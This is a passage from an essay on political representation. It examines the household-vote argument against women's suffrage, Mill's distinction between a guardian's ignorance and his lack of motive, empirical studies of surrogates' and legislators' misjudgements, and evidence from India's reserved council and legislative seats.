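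Millicent Garrett Fawcett, a leading suffragist who replied to the Appeal in July 1889, called representation "the motive power for the redress of legislative grievances". She overstated the case when she wrote of politicians that "the unrepresented are forgotten", since Parliament had passed laws to help wives in 1870 and 1882. But wives had to wait for those laws, and in July 1889 the Women's Suffrage Journal still had to devote a leading article to a bill about widows whose husbands left no will. The economist Grant Miller found in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) that after American women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose sharply and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent.

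Delay of this kind does not require ill will. Horace Bushnell, a Connecticut minister who opposed votes for women in *Women's Suffrage* (1869), thought men sincerely admired women and wished to protect them, but he conceded that man, without meaning to, was "gravitating steadily toward some practice of wrong against the sex". By his account, men had the very feelings that the motive premise requires, yet they kept adding to women's disadvantages.

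### A couple who disagree

The American leaflet's phrase about doubling or annulling is the most concise statement of the household theory. On this theory, a wife has no reason to vote, because her vote changes nothing if she agrees with her husband and cancels his if she disagrees.

This holds for a single couple but not for many. For example, a town with 1,000 married couples and no other adults might have to decide whether to close its public houses on Sundays.

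| Number of couples | Husband | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | for closing | for closing |
| 250 | against | for closing |
| 350 | against | against |

With one vote per household, cast by the husband, the town rejects Sunday closing by 600 to 400. If wives vote too, it approves by 1,050 to 950. In the 250 divided couples, husband and wife cancel each other's votes, as the leaflet promised, but under the household vote the town counts all 250 couples as opposed.

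If another 250 wives had disagreed with their husbands in the opposite direction, the disagreements would have cancelled out, and the household vote would have given the same result as letting everyone vote. So the household vote does little harm when couples disagree at random, but it distorts the result when wives tend to differ from their husbands in the same direction, which is when women have a distinct view that needs representing.

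A defender of the household vote might answer that a sensible man hears his wife's reasons before he votes, so his vote belongs to both of them. This is plausible on many questions. If they disagree about a treaty with France, neither stands to gain at the other's expense, and he may consider her reasons as honestly as his own. Either of them could still misjudge what is good for them both.

Husbands and wives do not argue on equal terms. Harriet Taylor Mill described a wife as obliged to consult her husband, who was not obliged to consult her. If she failed to persuade him, he voted his own way, even when her reasons were better. A wife who wanted something badly therefore had to get it by what Taylor Mill called "indirectness and management". John Stuart Mill thought this was bad for politics as well as for wives. He compared a wife's influence to that of a royal favourite who uses the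 back stairs, because she could sway a vote without being held responsible for it.

### When the law is about marriage

The household theory fails more completely when the question is how the law should divide rights between husband and wife. Suppose a wife earns £20 a year and a bill would let wives keep their wages. The household has the same £20 whether or not the bill passes. If a household has only one interest, it has no interest in this bill, and the theory gives no basis for deciding how its head should vote. Yet it matters to both husband and wife who controls the money.

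The treaty with France affected husband and wife in the same way, but here the husband is judging his own claim against hers. Taylor Mill called a husband's authority the only tribunal left in civilised life "in which the same person is judge and party". She was writing about authority in the home, but her description fits the household vote even better, because an electorate of husbands made the law that gave husbands their authority.

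When couples disagree about a treaty, some husbands will be on each side, so the errors of one household can offset those of another. This doesn't happen with a bill on wives' wages, because every husband has a financial interest in the same outcome. The result is still not certain, as the act of 1870 shows, because bachelors, widowers and fathers who worry about their sons-in-law also vote, but the wives whom the bill would benefit do not.

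Husbands who love their wives may well vote for the bill. Taylor Mill agreed that a generous husband often gives his wife more than a fair share. She even thought that husbands' power had reached the stage kings' power once had, when public opinion accepted arbitrary power but condemned its selfish use. But she worried about average men. The household vote represents women worst on the laws they need most. A wife whose husband would never touch her wages has little need of the bill, and the wife who needs it most is likely to have a husband who will vote against it.

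Opponents could reply that such laws do harm by teaching couples to see each other as rivals. Ward and her fellow signatories feared that the pursuit of equality would lead to "personal struggle and rivalry" between the sexes. It might in some marriages. But a husband and wife who quarrelled over her wages before 1870 were already rivals, and under common law the wages belonged to him.

Violence was the extreme case. In his 1867 speech, Mill said he would like to see an official return of the women beaten, kicked or trampled to death each year by their "male protectors". One column would give the number of deaths, a second the sentences of the men who were punished, and a third the amount of property someone had to steal to get the same sentence from the same judge. Mill expected the comparison to show how little a male legislature and male courts valued a woman's life.

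He had no figures to offer, and his table would have needed a fourth column for the sentences given to men who killed other men in fights. If judges were equally lenient with those men, the table would show that they cared too much about property, not that they cared too little about women. Even a complete table would not have shown how most husbands behaved, but it could have tested whether the state protected women when their husbands failed to. A woman whose husband beat her depended on judges and legislators to restrain him, and she had no part in choosing the legislators.

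Mill knew from his own marriage that a husband's good intentions could not change his legal position. Before he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a formal protest against the powers the law would give him over her and her property. He wanted to renounce them, but the law gave him no way to do so, and he could only promise in writing never to use them.

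## How a guardian can fail through ignorance or through lack of motive

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that each person is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests. He thought rulers could govern other people badly without being selfish, so he did not need to assume, as his father had, that people use unchecked power for themselves. It was enough that an excluded group's interest, without its "natural defenders", was "always in danger of being overlooked". When rulers did look at it, they saw it "with very different eyes" from those of the people it concerned.

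Mill's example was the working classes. Parliament had once tried to keep their wages down by law, he said, but its members now willingly gave up money for the workers' benefit and, if anything, gave too lavishly. He did not believe any rulers in history had more sincerely wanted to do their duty by the poor. Yet he thought hardly any member ever looked at a question as a working man would. He doubted that even one leading member of either House thought striking workers had a case against their employers.

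Mill thought the workers' view was only "sometimes quite as near" to the truth as the employers' view. He believed that members of Parliament wished the workers well but misjudged the dispute because they had heard only one side of it. His only evidence about what members believed was his own impression. Many members were also employers themselves, and it suited them to think that strikes were absurd, so someone who watched Parliament side with the employers could not easily have told whether its members did not understand the workers' case or did not want to.

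### Two ways to arrive at the same policy

A small model with invented numbers can separate the two possibilities. Suppose a legislator has to decide how many factory inspectors to appoint in a district where the workers have no vote. The best number for the workers is g. The best number for the legislator, who owns a mill, is h. He wants a few inspectors, because they will catch his competitors, but not as many as the workers need. He may also misjudge the workers' needs by some amount e, so that he thinks the best number for them is g + e. Finally, he gives their interest, as he understands it, a weight w. If w is 0 he ignores the workers, and if w is 1 he thinks of nothing else. The number he appoints is

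x = w(g + e) + (1 − w)h

Subtracting g from both sides gives the distance between what the workers get and what they need:

x − g = we + (1 − w)(h − g)

The term w × e is the knowledge failure, and (1 − w)(h − g) is the incentive failure. In the table, the workers always need ten inspectors.

| Guardian | Weight on the workers (w) | Error about their needs (e) | His own best number (h) | Inspectors appointed (x) |
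|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, half committed | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Devoted, mistaken | 1 | −3 | 4 | 7 |
| Selfish, with the same interest | 0 | any | 10 | 10 |

The half-committed legislator and the devoted one both appoint seven inspectors when the workers need ten. The half-committed legislator already knows what the workers need, so a report on factory accidents would not change his decision. Somebody has to penalize him for neglect or change his circumstances so that he prefers a number closer to ten, perhaps by making him pay compensation for injuries. Threats would not help the devoted legislator, who already cares only about the workers but needs the accident report to learn how many inspectors they need.

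Perfect information makes e zero but doesn't change the incentive failure. If h equals g, the incentive failure disappears however selfish the guardian is. A purely selfish legislator whose own best number is ten will appoint ten even if he knows nothing about the workers, because his weight of zero also removes the effect of his error. Dulany's shared burden was meant to work this way. A devoted legislator with the same interest who underestimated the workers' needs by three would appoint only seven, so the workers would be better off with the selfish one.

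The two failures can also cancel out. Suppose the half-committed legislator wrongly believes that the workers need sixteen inspectors. He appoints ten, halfway between sixteen and four, and ten is the number they actually need. If someone corrects his mistake, he will appoint only seven. A group that does well on one occasion therefore cannot conclude that its guardian is either well informed or well disposed.

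The model is greatly simplified. It relies on the doubtful assumptions that knowledge and motive are independent and that the group has a settled best policy for somebody to find.

### How well guardians know what people want

Studying guardians whose goodwill is not much in doubt helps to measure ignorance separately from selfishness. The relatives of seriously ill patients come close to meeting this condition. When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient has named, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

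Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. In these studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about hypothetical medical situations. Over 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. If every question had been a choice between accepting and refusing treatment, random guessing would have been right half the time, so knowing the patient would have closed only a little over a third of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy.

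Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better, and neither did those who had already discussed the patient's wishes. The second result is discouraging because a conversation is the obvious remedy for ignorance. These results came from imagined situations, and a relative at the bedside, with a doctor explaining the prognosis, might predict better or worse. But a relative filling in a questionnaire has almost nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so most of the error must come from ignorance. Shalowitz and colleagues called for research into whether another method could predict patients' wishes more accurately, a question that now arises about AI models too.

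Legislators have many more people to know, and they know them less well. In *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents*, Broockman and Skovron compared American state legislators' beliefs about their districts with estimates from a large national survey. The questions included whether the federal government should provide universal healthcare and whether it should abolish all its welfare programmes. Many of the legislators were badly wrong, and most in both parties overestimated how conservative voters were. The Conversation's *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are* describes a later survey of 866 officials in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, which found an error in the same direction. High office does not seem to help, since party leaders were no more accurate than ordinary members in research summarised in Poliscidata's *Political Leaders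 Don't Read Public Opinion Better Than Backbenchers*.

In *Do Women Politicians Know More about Women's Policy Preferences?*, Franceschet, Lucas and Rayment (2024) tested whether guardians do better with people like themselves. They asked 3,750 Canadians about four issues on which men and women tended to differ: low taxes, climate change, gentrification and a living wage for city contractors. They then asked 867 Canadian mayors and councillors to predict the answers of an imagined local constituent, a man or a woman aged either 35 or 65. The politicians were right 72 per cent of the time on climate change, 62 per cent on gentrification and the living wage, and 49 per cent on taxes, which was no better than chance.

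As a group, the politicians had a good sense of which way women's opinions differed from men's. But the women among them were no better than the men at predicting what a woman would say, and both sexes were more accurate about women than about men. Sharing the constituent's opinion helped most, making politicians about 37 percentage points more likely to predict it correctly. This suggests that many of them were projecting, or assuming that other people think as they do. A guardian who projects will seem well informed as long as the group agrees with him, but will be wrong when it disagrees, which is when the group most needs him to know what it thinks.

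Franceschet and her co-authors note that earlier studies regularly found politicians wrong about public opinion by 20 percentage points or more. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) argue that the way researchers ask the question may exaggerate such errors. In most studies, researchers ask for a single number, such as the average constituent's position on a left-right scale, but politicians seem to think of their constituents as a collection of different groups. Dias and his colleagues therefore asked 788 Canadian local politicians to give the single number and also to draw the whole spread of opinion in their municipality. The average of the drawings was much closer to the truth, and the tendency to overestimate conservatism fell by half.

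Some of the error remained, especially among right-leaning politicians. Politicians tended to start their drawings with constituents close to their own position, which suggests that they were projecting their own views onto the public. Politicians generally saw the public as more conservative than it is, and projection offset this error for those on the left but added to it for those on the right.

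All these studies measure knowledge of opinions, but the knowledge premise is about interests. A legislator might misjudge his district's opinion on healthcare and still vote in its interest. Inglis relied on this distinction when he defended the unreformed House. But someone who claims to know another person's interests better than that person should at least know what he thinks and why he disagrees. The constituents in these studies could also vote, so their representatives had good reason to find out what they wanted. It would be surprising if legislators knew more about people who could not vote.

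### Whether knowing is enough

Giving politicians the facts does not necessarily change what they do. According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting them did not change their opinions. This finding is about opinions rather than votes, and some of the politicians may have had good reasons for their views that did not depend on the number. But it is what we would expect from the model if a politician's positions depend on how much weight he gives a group rather than on what he knows about it.

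Motive is harder to observe than knowledge, because politicians have good reason to look as if they care. Black legislators in the United States do more than others to support measures that help Black Americans. They may do this because they care about the people affected or because they need Black votes. Evidence from the seats India reserves for women is open to the same doubt. The political scientist David Broockman asked a Black state legislator how he could prove that he cared. The legislator said he answered letters from Black people who lived outside his district and his white colleagues did not.

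In *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks' Interests* (2013), Broockman tested this remark with an experiment. In November 2010 he emailed all 6,928 state legislators in the country under the name Tyrone Washington, which most readers would take to be a Black man's name. The writer said he had lost his job and did not know how to get unemployment benefits. Broockman sent each legislator one email, randomly choosing whether it came from a city in the legislator's district or a distant city in the same state, and recorded whether they replied.

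Broockman describes a legislator's reasons for helping as βE + I. E is how much helping improves the legislator's chances of re-election, β is the extent to which anyone can reward or punish the legislator for it, and I is the legislator's own satisfaction in helping. Moving Washington out of the district reduces β but not I. A group with no vote anywhere is in a similar position, because its guardian has little reason to help except I.

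After Broockman removed bounced emails and some other doubtful cases, 5,593 legislators remained, 364 of them Black. The legislators answered 55.5 per cent of the emails from inside their districts and 28.9 per cent of those from outside. Ignorance cannot easily explain the difference, because the request was the same and just as easy to answer. Taking away most of the electoral reward nearly halved the response rate. Even so, more than a quarter of legislators helped a stranger who could do nothing for them, which is hard to reconcile with James Mill's view of human nature.

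Some legislators who ignored Washington's email from outside their districts may have assumed that his own legislator would deal with it. A few who did answer copied in a colleague from his city. That division of labour would be reasonable in a state where everyone has a representative, but it would not help a Manchester weaver or an Irish Catholic, who needed someone else's representative because he had none of his own.

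The reply rate fell by 27.5 percentage points among legislators who were not Black and by 14.7 among those who were. This difference of 12.8 points is Broockman's main evidence that Black legislators cared more about Washington for his own sake. But the drop was smaller among Black legislators largely because they answered constituents less often to begin with. By Broockman's estimates for the whole sample, they were about 10 points less likely than others to answer a constituent and only about 3 points more likely to answer an outsider.

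Broockman's second comparison is better. Most legislators who are not Black represent districts quite unlike those of Black legislators, and many are Republicans, while almost no Black legislators are. He therefore compared 339 Black legislators with 378 others of the same party whose districts had similar incomes and proportions of Black residents. The two groups answered their own constituents about equally often, but when the email came from outside the district, the reply rate fell by 18.5 percentage points more among the legislators who were not Black. This is good evidence that the two groups had different motives, if the matching accounted for everything that mattered.

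The experiment had no white correspondent, because there were too few Black legislators to divide into more groups. The Black legislators may therefore have been readier to help any stranger, or any unemployed person. Broockman made a partial check and found that Democrats, who generally support unemployment benefits more strongly, were no more likely than Republicans to answer the distant email. An earlier experiment, Butler and Broockman's *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?* (2011), did vary the race of the sender, who asked for help registering to vote. White and Black Democrats both responded more to constituents of their own race and party. But because the senders were constituents, the legislators may have been thinking of votes.

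Answering an email takes a few minutes, but a member for Bristol who defended Birmingham against Bristol's merchants would have risked his seat. Probably fewer than a quarter of members would take that risk for strangers.

### How ignorance and indifference reinforce each other

In the model, the guardian's error and the weight he gives the group can change separately, but in practice each affects the other. Finding out what people need takes time, and a legislator who gains nothing from them has little reason to spend it. The Irish Protestants whom Burke described could have talked to their Catholic neighbours but had no need to.

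People also tend to believe what suits them. The mill owner who would like four inspectors may persuade himself that the workers need only seven. He will then sincerely say that he is acting for the workers alone, and in the table he will look like the devoted legislator who has made a mistake. But his interest caused the mistake, so he may find fault with the accident report when it comes. The members of Parliament Mill described may have been in the same position on strikes.

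A guardian's information also depends on what the group chooses to tell him. In Maryland, where some districts elect several legislators, a researcher invited residents to contact a named Black or white representative of their own district. Black residents were twice as willing to write to the Black representative, according to an account of the experiment by Demos. People who expect to be ignored will not bother to write, and their representative may take their silence to mean that they are content. The same doubt applies to the shortage of petitions from Manchester that anti-reformers pointed to. The representative may meanwhile hear a great deal from other people. Marie (2025) links politicians' contact with business groups to misperceptions of public opinion that favour richer voters.

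The vote addresses both ignorance and lack of motive. A candidate who needs the mill workers' votes has a reason to visit them, and he learns about the unguarded machinery while he is there. If he then does nothing, they can remove him. He learns very little from the ballot itself, since a defeated member cannot tell whether he lost over factory inspectors or the price of beer. The vote adds to his knowledge mainly by giving him a reason to seek it. A petition can explain a grievance in far more detail, but he can ignore it.

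The law on strikes changed after working men got the vote, much as Mill had hoped. The Reform Act of 1867 enfranchised many of them in the towns. In the same year the government set up a royal commission on trade unions, and one of its members, the lawyer Frederic Harrison, put the unions' case in a minority report. In 1871 Parliament gave unions legal protection, but on the same day it passed another act that let magistrates jail pickets. The unions campaigned against that act at the election of 1874, when two miners' leaders also won seats in the Commons. In 1875 Parliament repealed it, allowed peaceful picketing, and stopped treating a workman's ordinary breach of contract as a crime.

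We can't tell from this history how much members acted on what they had learned and how much on what they feared. But in 1871 members already had the commission's evidence, and many workers already had votes, yet members still voted to punish pickets. It seems to have mattered that the unions made this particular act an election issue, so candidates had to have an answer about it.

### Interests that nobody has put into words

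The model also assumes that the workers' best policy is a definite number, which the guardian either knows or does not. Sometimes nobody, including the group itself, knows it yet. Anne Phillips and Jane Mansbridge, who write on descriptive representation, think this is when it matters most who the representative is.

Phillips argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that if a group's interests were already clear, it would hardly matter who spoke for them. But legislators spend much of their time on questions that no party mentioned at the election, and they bargain over options that did not exist when people voted. They have to rely on their own sense of what matters, which comes partly from their experience. Women may also have concerns that they have never thought of as political, because nobody in politics has treated those concerns that way. Phillips did not claim that all women want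 the same things, and she called electing more of them a shot in the dark, though more likely to succeed than leaving the decisions to men.

Mansbridge, in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), answered her title with a "contingent 'yes'". In her view, the benefits of descriptive representation outweigh its drawbacks only in some circumstances. One is when a history of mistrust keeps a group from talking freely to outsiders, as the Maryland experiment suggests can happen. Another is when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that they have not yet become demands on which candidates take sides. Voters then cannot choose a representative by promises, because candidates have made none about those interests. They may do best to choose someone whose experience will help her recognise the problem when it arises.

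The United States Senate seems to have come close to failing through ignorance in 1993. Congress had for decades renewed a design patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included a Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, persuaded a committee to refuse the renewal, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina then tried to restore it on the Senate floor. The Senate first supported him by 52 to 48. Moseley-Braun told her colleagues what the flag meant to the descendants of enslaved people, and a few hours later they rejected the renewal by 75 to 25. Most of the senators who changed sides presumably had nothing to gain by it and had not thought about the question until she made them.

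A poll of Black voters would not have warned those senators, because no pollster would have thought to ask about design patents. The Canadian study is a limited test of Phillips's and Mansbridge's arguments for the same reason. Women politicians were no better than men at predicting women's answers, but the researchers had already chosen and worded the questions. The study did not measure the separate ability to notice that a question needs asking. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that women in office know what other women think. *Women in the House*, a study of the Canadian House of Commons, describes the hope that they will bring a shared experience into debate, but a well-paid professional may share less of it than she supposes with the woman who cleans her office.

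A government could appoint a mill worker to speak for mill workers who had no vote, and she might notice things that no mill owner would. But if the government could also dismiss her, she would have a reason to keep quiet about some of them.

### Voters make mistakes too

A defender of guardianship can accept most of this and reply that people often misjudge their own interests too. If the workers in the model decide for themselves, they give their own interest full weight, so the incentive failure disappears. But they may be wrong by d, and the result is then g + d. If they fear that strict inspection will close the mill, they may choose five inspectors when they need ten, and the guardian who appointed seven would have protected them better.

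Nothing in the algebra rules this out. In practice, though, the workers have one advantage, because they live with the result. If five inspectors are too few, some workers will lose fingers, and at the next election they will have a reason to ask for more inspectors. The guardian won't be injured and may go on thinking that seven is plenty. This advantage is large for factory safety, where the harm is obvious, but much smaller for something like a tariff, because a worker may never find out why his bread became more expensive.

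The reply also applies to voters. The electors who chose the guardian misjudge their own interests too, and defenders of virtual representation did not propose to take away their votes for it. The defenders would have to show that the excluded group makes worse mistakes about itself than its guardian makes about it. The failures of loving relatives and experienced politicians suggest that this is hard to show, even setting motive aside.

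Brady's (1977) introduction to *Mill on Politics & Society* describes Mill's lasting doubts about whether ordinary people could deal wisely with complex public questions without help. In the 1830s Mill feared a sudden influx of ignorant voters and wanted to extend the franchise slowly. He thought that a carefully selected body of experts should make the decisions and that the public should be able to hold them strictly to account. This arrangement deals with the two failures separately, since expertise reduces error and accountability gives the experts a motive to serve the public. But it protects only the people who can hold the experts to account. In a later chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill proposed to deny the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic. Those people would have had to depend on the goodwill of rulers who saw their interests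 very differently than they did.

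## What reserved seats in India show about who represents whom

Answering Broockman's emails took legislators a few minutes, whereas India's village councils provide evidence about how politicians spend public money. Since the 1990s, Indian law has required a third of these councils to be headed by a woman, and officials choose those councils by a rule that works much like a lottery. Researchers can therefore compare what women and men do with the same office when the voters are the same.

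### The councils and the rule of three

India's Parliament passed the Seventy-third Amendment to the constitution in December 1992, and it took effect the next year. The amendment required the states to hold regular elections for village councils and gave the councils the main responsibility for local development. A council, or *gram panchayat*, serves about 10,000 people in 5 to 15 villages. It maintains wells, roads and public buildings, mostly with state money, and decides who qualifies for welfare programmes. In West Bengal, voters elect the councillors, who then choose one of themselves as head, or *pradhan*. The head has no veto, but she is the only full-time member, and she keeps office hours so that villagers can bring her requests.

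The amendment reserved a third of council seats and a third of headships for women, so only women may stand for them. It also reserved seats and headships for the Scheduled Castes, once called "untouchables", and the Scheduled Tribes, in proportion to their numbers. West Bengal at first reserved only ordinary council seats for women. After the 1993 election women held 36 per cent of the seats, but only 196 of the state's 3,324 councils had a woman head. In 1998 the state began reserving headships too.

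Officials in each district list the councils by a serial number that predates the reform. They reserve every third headship on the list for a woman, starting with the first council at one election and the second at the next. They do this separately for headships reserved for Scheduled Castes, those reserved for Scheduled Tribes, and the rest. Because the serial numbers are unrelated to what voters care about, researchers can compare reserved councils with the others to see what difference a woman head makes. If they instead compared places that had elected a woman with places that had not, the first group might have better wells because voters there already cared more about wells, or about women.

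### Water, roads and schools

In *Women as Policy Makers*, the economists Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) used this rule to study 265 councils, by their own count, in two districts. Their main tables cover 161 councils in Birbhum, in West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer and drier district in Rajasthan. For Birbhum, they rebuilt the list of reserved councils from the serial numbers and found that officials had followed the rule exactly. In each village, they asked a group of residents to draw a map of the local wells, roads and other facilities, then asked which ones the council had built or repaired in the previous two years.

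They also needed to know what women and men wanted, so they recorded the formal requests and complaints that each sex had brought to the council in the previous six months. They did this instead of asking people directly, which invites respectable answers. Making a request takes some effort, so people presumably make one only about something that matters to them.

The table gives each subject's share of the requests about public works, then what the researchers found in villages with and without a reserved headship.

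| District and good | Women's requests | Men's requests | Head's post reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbhum, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired | 14.7 |
| Birbhum, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% in good condition | 23% |
| Birbhum, education | 6% | 12% | 0.06 council-run centres per village | 0.12 |
| Birbhum, irrigation | 4% | 20% | 3.0 facilities built or repaired | 3.4 |
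| Udaipur, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired | 4.7 |
| Udaipur, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% in good condition | 98% |

Women fetch the water in both districts, and villages where the headship was reserved for women had over 50% more water facilities. The estimate for Birbhum is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from about one facility to seventeen. The difference in council-run schools was statistically weak at the village level but clearer when the researchers compared whole councils. Irrigation did not fit the pattern, because men asked for it far more often than women, yet women heads provided about as much of it as other heads.

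The results for roads are the most convincing. In Birbhum, where women supply most of the labour on road works, women asked for roads more often than men did, and roads were better under women heads. In Udaipur, both sexes work on the roads, but men also travel on them to look for jobs. Men asked for roads more often there, and roads were slightly worse under women heads. If women heads were more diligent than men, or worse at managing builders, the difference between their roads and men's should have gone the same way in both districts.

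Women heads in Birbhum were also poorer and less educated than the men, and 89 per cent of those in reserved posts had never sat on a council before. So Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared them with men who were also new to the post, with heads who could not stand again because their post was about to become reserved, and with men in posts reserved for Scheduled Castes or Tribes, who were about as poor as the women. In each comparison, women heads still favoured the goods that women asked for, to almost the same degree.

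The women heads seem to have spent more on water because they wanted it themselves. Women in one village might complain about the well while women in the next complained about something else, and a woman head was no more likely than a man to follow those local differences. In the inspector model, she corresponds to the guardian whose own best number happens to be close to the group's. This also fits the Canadian finding that women politicians are no better than men at predicting what other women think. Women heads may do better for other women because they share those women's interests, even if they have no special knowledge of them.

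That gives some support to one part of the old doctrine. Burke and Dulany both thought that a shared interest could bind a guardian to people he did not have to answer to. But here the interest had to be quite specific. Although men in Birbhum drank the same water as their wives and shared a broad interest in the village's prosperity, they did not have to carry the water home as their wives did.

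### Why votes alone had not moved the wells

Chattopadhyay and Duflo offer a model of why a man who wanted to become or stay head might not have built the wells that women wanted, even though women in these villages could vote and were about as numerous as men. In their model, candidates cannot make binding promises, so whoever wins tries to do what he or she personally prefers. Standing for office is harder for women than for men, since many families disapprove of a woman who campaigns in public. The winner gets only part of what he or she wants, because the mostly male local elite pushes for something else.

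In an example with invented numbers, policies lie on a scale from 0, the most favourable to women, to 1, the most favourable to men. The voter in the middle wants 0.5 and the elite wants 0.8. The resulting policy is halfway between what the head wants and what the elite wants.

The man most sympathetic to women wants 0.4. If he becomes head, the result is 0.6, which is further towards the men's end than the 0.5 the middle voter wants. A woman who wants 0.1 would produce 0.45, which is closer to 0.5, so she would beat him. But suppose standing is as bad for her as a policy shift of 0.3 away from what she wants. Moving the result from 0.6 to 0.45 gains her only 0.15, so she does not stand, and the village gets 0.6 although most people in it would have preferred 0.45.

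When the post is reserved for women and no woman stands, the elite decides and the result is 0.8. A woman now gains 0.35 by standing, which is enough to outweigh the burden of standing. The new policy suits women better, and it also suits the middle voter, who may well be a man.

The model can also give the opposite result. If standing cost her 0.4, she would still not stand, and neither would any other woman unless she wanted something more extreme. The reserved post could then end up benefiting the elite. In practice somebody always stands, though villagers call a head who is only a front for others a "shadow pradhan".

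### Husbands who govern

The most familiar complaint about reserved headships is that a woman holds the post while her husband does the work. Indians call such a man a *sarpanch pati* or *pradhan pati*, meaning the head's husband. This reverses the idea behind the household vote, in which a man was supposed to speak for his wife, since the wife may now have to speak for her husband.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo give some idea of how common this was in Birbhum in 2000. Of the women in reserved posts, 43 per cent said their husbands helped them, compared with 13 per cent of heads in unreserved posts who had help from a spouse. Seventeen per cent of the women had a spouse who had once been elected to the council, compared with 2 per cent of the other heads. Interviewers also noted that three quarters of the women hesitated over their answers. None of this measures control, since a husband's help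 could mean either explaining a budget or signing it. A woman who had handed everything over to her husband might also have preferred not to tell an interviewer.

If husbands really governed in many of these villages and spent as other men did, the study's estimate understates what women do when they hold power, though it is still the right estimate of what the reservation itself achieves. Suppose a fifth of the women in Birbhum were fronts for such husbands. Their villages would show no difference in water facilities, so for the average difference to be nine, the other women must have built about eleven more than men. If all 43 per cent had been fronts, the figure would be about sixteen.

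These husbands may also have been unlike other male heads. They came from poorer families and smaller villages, and perhaps cared more about water for that reason. But men in posts reserved for Scheduled Castes and Tribes had similar backgrounds and still spent less on what women wanted, which counts against this explanation. It would also be strange if husbands in Birbhum wanted better roads than other men did and husbands in Udaipur wanted worse ones, in line with their wives' requests. The husbands therefore cannot easily explain the results, but they are a good reason not to treat the share of women in office as a measure of women's power.

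### Seats in the state legislatures

India has reserved seats for Scheduled Castes and Tribes in its state legislatures since 1950, when the constitution came into force. Scheduled Castes are about 16 per cent of the population and Scheduled Tribes about 8 per cent, and both are much poorer than average. In a reserved constituency only members of the group may stand, but everyone votes. Nearly all the seats these groups win are reserved. In 1967 they won only 12 of the 2,723 seats open to anyone.

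Pande (2003), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, relied on a delay in adjusting reserved seats rather than on a lottery. A group's share of a state's population changes every year, but its share of reserved seats changes only at the first election after new census figures arrive. For some years, a state may therefore have fewer reserved seats than the group's share of the population would justify, while a neighbouring state that has just voted may have the right number. This allowed Pande to distinguish the effect of a group having more legislators from the effect of it having more voters. She used records from 16 states between 1960 and 1992.

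According to published estimates summarised in *From quotas to classrooms* (Owens, Upward and Vinod, 2026), each extra percentage point of seats for Scheduled Castes raised the share of state government jobs reserved for disadvantaged groups by about 0.6 of a point, but had no effect on welfare spending for Scheduled Castes. An extra point of seats for Scheduled Tribes raised the share of the state's budget spent on welfare programmes for them by about 0.8 of a point, but had no effect on job quotas. Pande thinks each group's legislators pursued what their people could best use. Scheduled Castes were better educated and lived all over a state, so they could take up government jobs, while Scheduled Tribes lived closer together and gained more from housing and other local projects.

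These gains came with a smaller share of the budget for education. In the 2002 version of her paper, Pande found that total spending did not change, but that each extra percentage point of seats reserved for either group lowered that share by a little under 0.4 percentage points. This may have hurt poor children outside both groups, and presumably many inside them.

She argues on theoretical grounds that if parties could hold their members to a programme, they would choose whatever programme won votes, and who stood for them would make no difference to policy. The reserved seats changed policy, so the parties evidently did not have that much control.

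### Studies that found little

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied village council presidencies reserved for Scheduled Castes and Tribes in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. They surveyed voters, councillors, presidents and officials, and found that reservation did little to direct benefits to the groups it was meant to help. They suggest this is because a president from a Scheduled Caste may owe her position to a party with members from many castes, whom she has to reward.

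A critic could object that the study examined who received material benefits and not status or self-respect. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments on government, notes in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* that the study covered a single round of elections. The study could not measure social effects of that kind.

Jensenius (2015), in *Development from representation?*, compared more than 3,100 state constituencies in 15 states. She matched reserved constituencies with unreserved ones that had looked similar in 1971. By 2001, after thirty years of reservation, she found no difference between them in overall development or in how well Scheduled Castes in particular were doing. The politicians and civil servants she interviewed described members who depended on their party for the nomination and on other castes for most of their votes.

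Owens and colleagues have since checked this result with a different method. The number of reserved seats in a district depends on its Scheduled Caste population, and officials generally reserve the constituencies where Scheduled Castes make up the largest share of the population. In the Punjab district of Ropar, for example, Scheduled Castes were 22.6 per cent of the population, so one of the five constituencies was reserved. Owens and colleagues compared constituencies that just qualified with ones that just missed out, since the two groups are probably much alike. They again found no effect on development up to 2011, even though by then members had their own funds for local projects.

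They did find an effect on schools. An act that took effect in 2010 required private schools to give a quarter of their primary places to children from poor families and disadvantaged groups, and many states enforced it badly. In constituencies reserved after the boundaries changed in 2008, private school enrolment was 1.6 percentage points higher among all children and 0.8 points higher among Scheduled Caste children. The effect is quite small, and caste may not fully explain it, because the members for these constituencies were also younger and more often women. Still, it suggests that a member with little control over the budget can help her group when a national law already entitles it to a benefit and somebody has to press officials to provide it.

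Some village-level evidence about caste is also positive. In a 2010 study of anti-poverty programmes in West Bengal, Pranab Bardhan, Dilip Mookherjee and Monica Parra Torrado found easier access to credit in villages with headships reserved for Scheduled Castes or Tribes.

### Why the studies disagree

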